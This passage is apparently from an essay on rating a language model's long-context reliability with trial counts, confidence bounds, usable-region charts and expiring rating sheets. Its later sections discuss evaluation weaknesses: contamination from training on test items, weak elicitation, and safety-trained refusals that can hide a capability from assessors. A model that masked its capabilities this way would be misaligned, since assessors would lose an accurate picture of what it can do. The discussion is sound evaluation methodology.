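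The evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance, at 628 for each task and length. With that many trials, a model can fail twice and still support a claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence. To support 90%, it can fail up to 50 times. Testing starts at 50,000 tokens and stops for a task once the model misses the 90% level. These are the failures out of 628:

| Input length (tokens) | Named clause | Clause list | Price on a date |
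|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 13 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 41 | 97 |
| 400,000 | 8 | 118 | Not tested |
| 900,000 | 38 | Not tested | Not tested |

The lower confidence bound L is the success rate at which a model would have f or fewer failures in n trials exactly 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) (1 − L)^i L^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to f

For two failures, the sum has three terms. A model with a true success rate of 99% would have no failures in 628 trials 0.18% of the time, one failure 1.15% of the time and two failures 3.65% of the time. These add up to 4.98%, so the bound is just above 99%. Solving the same equation for 38, 41 and 44 failures gives the other bounds on the sheet:

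| Task | Limit at 90% reliability | Limit at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Named clause | 900,000 tokens (38 failures, bound 92.1%) | 200,000 tokens (2 failures, bound 99.0%) |
| Clause list | 200,000 tokens (41 failures, bound 91.6%) | 50,000 tokens (2 failures, bound 99.0%) |
| Price on a date | 100,000 tokens (44 failures, bound 91.1%) | None established |

The rest of the sheet gives the accepted maximum and the rating conditions:

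| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Model version | Alder 2, release of November 2, 2026 |
| Accepted maximum | 1,000,000 tokens, including the answer |
| Text | English supply contracts, from a pool of 3,000 |
| Competing text | 20 competing clauses in each input |
| Position of the evidence | Random |
| Settings | Default effort, one attempt, no search tool |
| Failures | Wrong, incomplete or unreadable answers; server errors listed separately |
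| Confidence level | 95% for each limit |
| Test dates | November 9–20, 2026 |
| Expiry | February 20, 2027, or any earlier change to the model, its instructions or the serving software |

The rule for server errors follows *MWE-ECL* (2026), a test of how well models use distant context. The test counts unreadable answers as wrong but reports provider failures separately. A buyer who needs an answer every time should count server errors as failures too.

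A missing rating doesn't prove that a model's true success rate is below the rated level. At 400,000 tokens, Alder 2 failed to find the named clause 8 times, and a model with a true success rate of 99% would do at least that badly about 29% of the time. Even a model that succeeds 99.5% of the time would pass the 99% test only about 39% of the time. The developer of such a model could run a longer test to earn the rating.

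Because the evaluator tests the lengths in order and stops at the first miss, each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too high. With six limits, the chance that at least one is too high could reach 30%. To be 95% confident in the whole sheet, the evaluator would need about 99.2% confidence in each limit. That would raise the shortest possible test for 99% reliability from 299 trials to 477.

The trials are also not fully independent. If the contracts average 3,000 tokens, a 900,000-token input uses 300 of them, a tenth of the pool, so different inputs share many contracts. The uncertainty at that length is therefore somewhat larger than the bound implies.

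### The usable region

All the limits on the sheet assume 20 competing clauses, meaning clauses that mention a price rise but require notice. To see what happens with more or fewer, the evaluator varies both stress variables and records where the model still meets the 90% level. The result is similar to a transistor's safe operating area:

| Input length (tokens) | 0 competing clauses | 5 | 20 | 80 |
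|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | List only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 400,000 | List only | List only | Neither | Neither |
| 200,000 | Both | Both | List only | Neither |
| 100,000 | Both | Both | Both | List only |
| 50,000 | Both | Both | Both | List only |

"List only" means the model can produce the clause list at 90% reliability but not the price on a given date. The usable region covers 14 of the 20 squares for the list and 8 for the price. A seller who tested with no competing clauses could advertise 900,000 tokens for the list, although the limit with 20 competing clauses is 200,000.

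For the three new columns, the evaluator can run 61 trials per square and allow up to two failures in each. The 95% confidence applies to each square separately, so the outline as a whole is less certain.

Competing text needs a strict definition. In an experiment in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, one easily confused decoy among 50 distractors cut accuracy by about a third, and two cut it by about two-thirds. Codes with a clearly different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as the added text became more similar to the evidence. The sheet should therefore print a sample competing clause as well as the number.

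The effect of a harder task can depend on the answer format. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that when models chose from a list of answers, easily confused text lowered scores on two-step questions by 14 points more than on simpler ones. With free-form answers, the difference was 5 points in the other direction. An evaluator who tests with multiple-choice questions can't assume that the same region applies to written answers.

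The chart also helps with planning. Suppose the lawyer has 900,000 tokens of contracts with 80 competing clauses, which is outside the region for both tasks. If the lawyer splits them into 18 batches of 50,000 tokens, each batch has four or five competing clauses on average. The sheet gives 99% reliability for the clause list at that length, even with 20 competing clauses. All 18 lists would be right about 83% of the time if failures are independent, and at least 82% of the time even if they aren't.

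### Why a flat percentage doesn't work

A simpler rule would be to use at most 60% of any context window, or 600,000 tokens for Alder 2. At 90% reliability, the rule would waste a third of the model's rated capacity for finding a named clause, yet allow three times the limit for the clause list and six times the limit for the price on a date. At 99% reliability, it would exceed every limit on the sheet. The same increase in length can hurt some tasks much more than others, as Dhara and Sheth found with single-passage and multi-passage questions.

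A fixed percentage works for capacitors because the rated voltage reflects what the part can withstand, and engineers know from long experience how lower voltages reduce failures. A context window, however, mainly reflects what the servers accept. If Alder 2's developer raised the window to two million tokens without improving the model, the 60% rule would allow 1.2 million.

Without measurements, staying well below the maximum is still better than filling the window, but nobody would know how reliable the model is at 60% of the window. Once an evaluator has measured a limit of 200,000 tokens, an engineer can reasonably derate it to, say, 150,000 if the real contracts are messier than the tested ones.

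### Who checks the answer

US aircraft rules set a lower standard for a part when other parts would take over its load if it failed. AI users could similarly require 99% reliability when the output goes unchecked and 90% when a person or program checks it.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests and a checker catches nine out of ten failures. Wrong answers then get through on 1% of requests, the same rate as for an unchecked model that is 99% reliable. This holds only if the checker catches that many. If half the failures are obvious and the checker catches them all, but the other half are subtle and it catches only a fifth of them, wrong answers get through on 4% of requests.

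Braband and Schäbe (2020) say in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that assistance systems normally need no formal safety level if a human can always override them. But the human still has to notice that the system is wrong, and Zhao cites an experiment in which people overlooked some of the errors in model answers, especially on difficult questions.

The three tasks differ in how easy they are to check. The lawyer can open the contract and see whether the named clause is there, so the 90% limit of 900,000 tokens may be enough. For the clause list, a program can confirm that each quoted clause appears in the contracts, but it can't find clauses the model left out. A person could find them only by reading everything, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The lawyer should therefore use the 99% limit of 50,000 tokens for the list. Finding the price on a date has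 the same problem if the model misses an amendment, and that task has no 99% limit.

Evaluators also need to test the model separately from its checker. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends recording what the model produced before any other component acts on it. Otherwise, a good checker can hide a decline in the model until someone replaces the checker.

### Failures without a single mechanism

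Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying hardware methods to AI. Hardware engineers measure how often parts fail at random, but software failures are systematic. They come from design faults and recur whenever the conditions that trigger them do. Khlaaf argues that treating such failures as random won't uncover the design problems behind them.

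The best reply is that a user can still estimate how often failures will happen. As Zhao explains, even a deterministic program fails unpredictably for its users, because nobody knows which future inputs will trigger its faults. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A failure rate is therefore more useful to users than a count of faults. Braband and Schäbe similarly propose treating an AI system as statistically predictable and giving it part of the failure budget that safety engineers reserve for random faults.

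This reply justifies measuring reliability but not extrapolating it. An engineer can calculate a transistor's limit at 100 °C from its limit at 25 °C, but nobody can calculate Alder 2's limit with 80 competing clauses from its limit with 20. Braband and Schäbe also want assessors to analyze the model itself, partly because operating experience accumulates too slowly. They cite a requirement of 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest safety level, or about 340 years for one machine. Their worked example analyzes a classifier that sorts objects using one number, which is far easier to analyze than a language model.

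### Uses that nobody has sampled

Language models have too many uses for any test to represent them all. Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A self-driving system, for example, might be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Alder 2's sheet covers English supply contracts, so its ratings don't apply to medical records.

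Even within one kind of work, a model's average score depends on the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights test results by how often a user performs each kind of task. According to Zhao, the evaluation included two reading-comprehension tests on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. GPT-4o would average 87.3% for a user whose work was 90% like the first test and 10% like the second, and 58.8% for a user with the opposite mix.

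Narrowing the domain only partly solves the problem. Users word the same request differently, and Zhao cites a study in which changing only the prompt's format shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that each task starts in a fresh session, and acknowledge that this doesn't hold for agents whose earlier actions affect later ones. A law firm can at least check whether the sheet applies to its own work. If Alder 2 correctly handles 29 randomly chosen requests from the firm in a row, that supports 90% reliability for the firm's own contracts.

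### Arbitrary thresholds and training to the test

The choice of 90% or 99% as the reliability level is arbitrary. So is the 8-ohm load in the US amplifier rule, which is useful because every seller has to use it. If the sheet also lists the failures at each length, a reader who needs 95% reliability can work out the limit for that level.

The definition of a failure is harder to change afterward. Alder 2 fails if it leaves out one clause, whether the clause affects a small pencil order or the firm's largest contract. Readers can't tell minor failures from serious ones if they see only the total. The evaluator could add severity levels, as Zhao does, but reviewers may disagree about where to draw the lines between them.

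Developers can also train their models for a fixed public test. Training on contract tasks is fine if it makes the model better at reading customers' contracts, but it is a problem if the model learns the test questions. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that such contamination can be hard to detect, for example when the training data contains a translated copy of the test.

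An independent tester could publish the method and a few examples but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Buyers would then have to trust the tester, since they couldn't repeat the exact test. A developer could still train on similar questions. Only comparing the model's test results with its results on customers' own documents would show whether the improvement carried over.

### What the test costs

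The tests for Alder 2's limits take 7,536 requests. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, which double for inputs above 272,000 tokens, the input would cost about $28,000. Testing every task at every length would cost about $56,000, so stopping after a miss halves the cost. The extra columns in the usable-region chart add about $11,000. These are small amounts for a company that sells a leading model, but a small law firm couldn't afford to repeat the whole test.

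Preparing the answers may cost more than running the model. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to mark up each contract, the pool of 3,000 takes 500 hours. The developer can reuse the pool for later versions of the model as long as the pool stays secret.

Simpler tests can be much cheaper. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far 205 models could count before they failed and gave a confidence interval for each limit. Testing all the proprietary models in the set cost about $200. But a 99% rating for agents on day-long jobs would need hundreds of such jobs, each with a checked result. The objection about cost still applies there, and a developer may be able to support only a lower reliability level.

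### Ratings that go out of date

OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months, so a rating may soon be out of date. The sheet therefore gives a version and an expiry date. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI assurance, recommended something similar in a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company wants assessments of high-risk systems to state the operating envelope and the changes that require a new assessment.

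A developer might avoid a full retest by showing that the new version is equivalent to the old one, within a margin chosen beforehand. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims about models that developers had shrunk to run more cheaply. None of its sources had declared such a margin, so the audit had to apply its own margin of two percentage points.

An expiry date doesn't protect a buyer if the provider changes the model without telling anyone. The buyer could run 29 test questions every night and raise an alarm if the model fails two or more. At 99% reliability, this check would give a false alarm about once a month. If reliability fell to 90%, it would raise the alarm on about 80% of nights. If reliability fell only to 97%, it would do so on about 22% of nights, so the change would take longer to notice.

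### Upper bounds for dangerous capabilities

A user needs a level that the model will reach, while a risk assessor needs a level that it won't exceed. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 60 attempts at a cyberattack task. Its true success rate is at least 1.4% and at most 12.4%, with each bound calculated separately at 95% confidence. A security company that wants to use the model for authorized testing should rely on the lower bound, while a government worried about attackers should plan for the upper one.

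If the model fails every time, the zero-failure formula still applies, with successes and failures swapped. After 299 failures in a row, an assessor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be about 0.05%, and an assessor would need about 5,800 straight failures to show this with the same confidence.

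More trials don't help if the testers use the model badly. Poor testing usually does users little harm, because the model may turn out better than its rating. But it can make a risk assessor's upper bound on the model's capabilities completely wrong. For example, someone who tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the Standard harness would have greatly underestimated it, however many puzzles they used.

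Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that tests can detect dangerous capability levels only with sufficient elicitation, meaning enough effort to bring out the model's full ability. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that tests may also miss a capability because the model's safety training makes it refuse. Attackers also choose their inputs in response to the defenses, so their requests are not a random sample of normal use.

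Some arguments for releasing a model depend entirely on an upper bound on its capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument" that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Failed attempts to elicit harm support this claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard enough, and a single success can disprove it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless considers capabilities easier to evaluate than risk, which explains why AI companies use capabilities to decide when a model needs more safeguards.

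### Safety margins and doubts about the engineering analogy

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a safety margin in decisions about severe risks. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people bypass. Developers who sign the code must also match the skills of likely attackers when they test a model, and report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold. These conditions are much like the expiry conditions on Alder 2's sheet.

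The code doesn't set the size of the margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy based mainly on an earlier draft of the code, also ties margins to uncertainty without giving a general formula. A later version, METR (2025), still calls for "appropriate safety margins".

One basis the code suggests for setting a margin is the accuracy of earlier assessments. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that could succeed at 20% of certain attack tasks. The model with 3 successes in 60 has an upper bound of 12.4%, below the threshold. If better tools had doubled the scores of similar models after their release, the company should allow for about 25% and add the safeguards. Still, past models may be a poor guide to how much the next one will improve with better tools. Transistor makers have a firmer basis for their margins because they can test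 finished parts to destruction.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, doubt that traditional safety arguments apply to AI without major changes. Aircraft and nuclear engineers start from a detailed specification and analyze how the parts can fail, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it and often have no agreed correct answer to test against. A company that builds on someone else's model may also be unable to stop the provider from changing it.

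These doubts are a bigger problem for upper bounds than for Alder 2's sheet. The sheet covers a fixed version and tasks with known answers, so sampling can support its limits without an explanation of how the model works. An upper bound has to cover ways of using the model that nobody has tried yet, and no sample of today's methods can represent those.

Even a well-supported reliability rating does not establish that a system is safe. Khlaaf stresses that a system can cause harm while doing what its designers intended. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a reliable system can also be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. If Alder 2 handled a million requests at 99% reliability, it could still fail 10,000 times, and the sheet does not show how much damage the worst of those failures would do.
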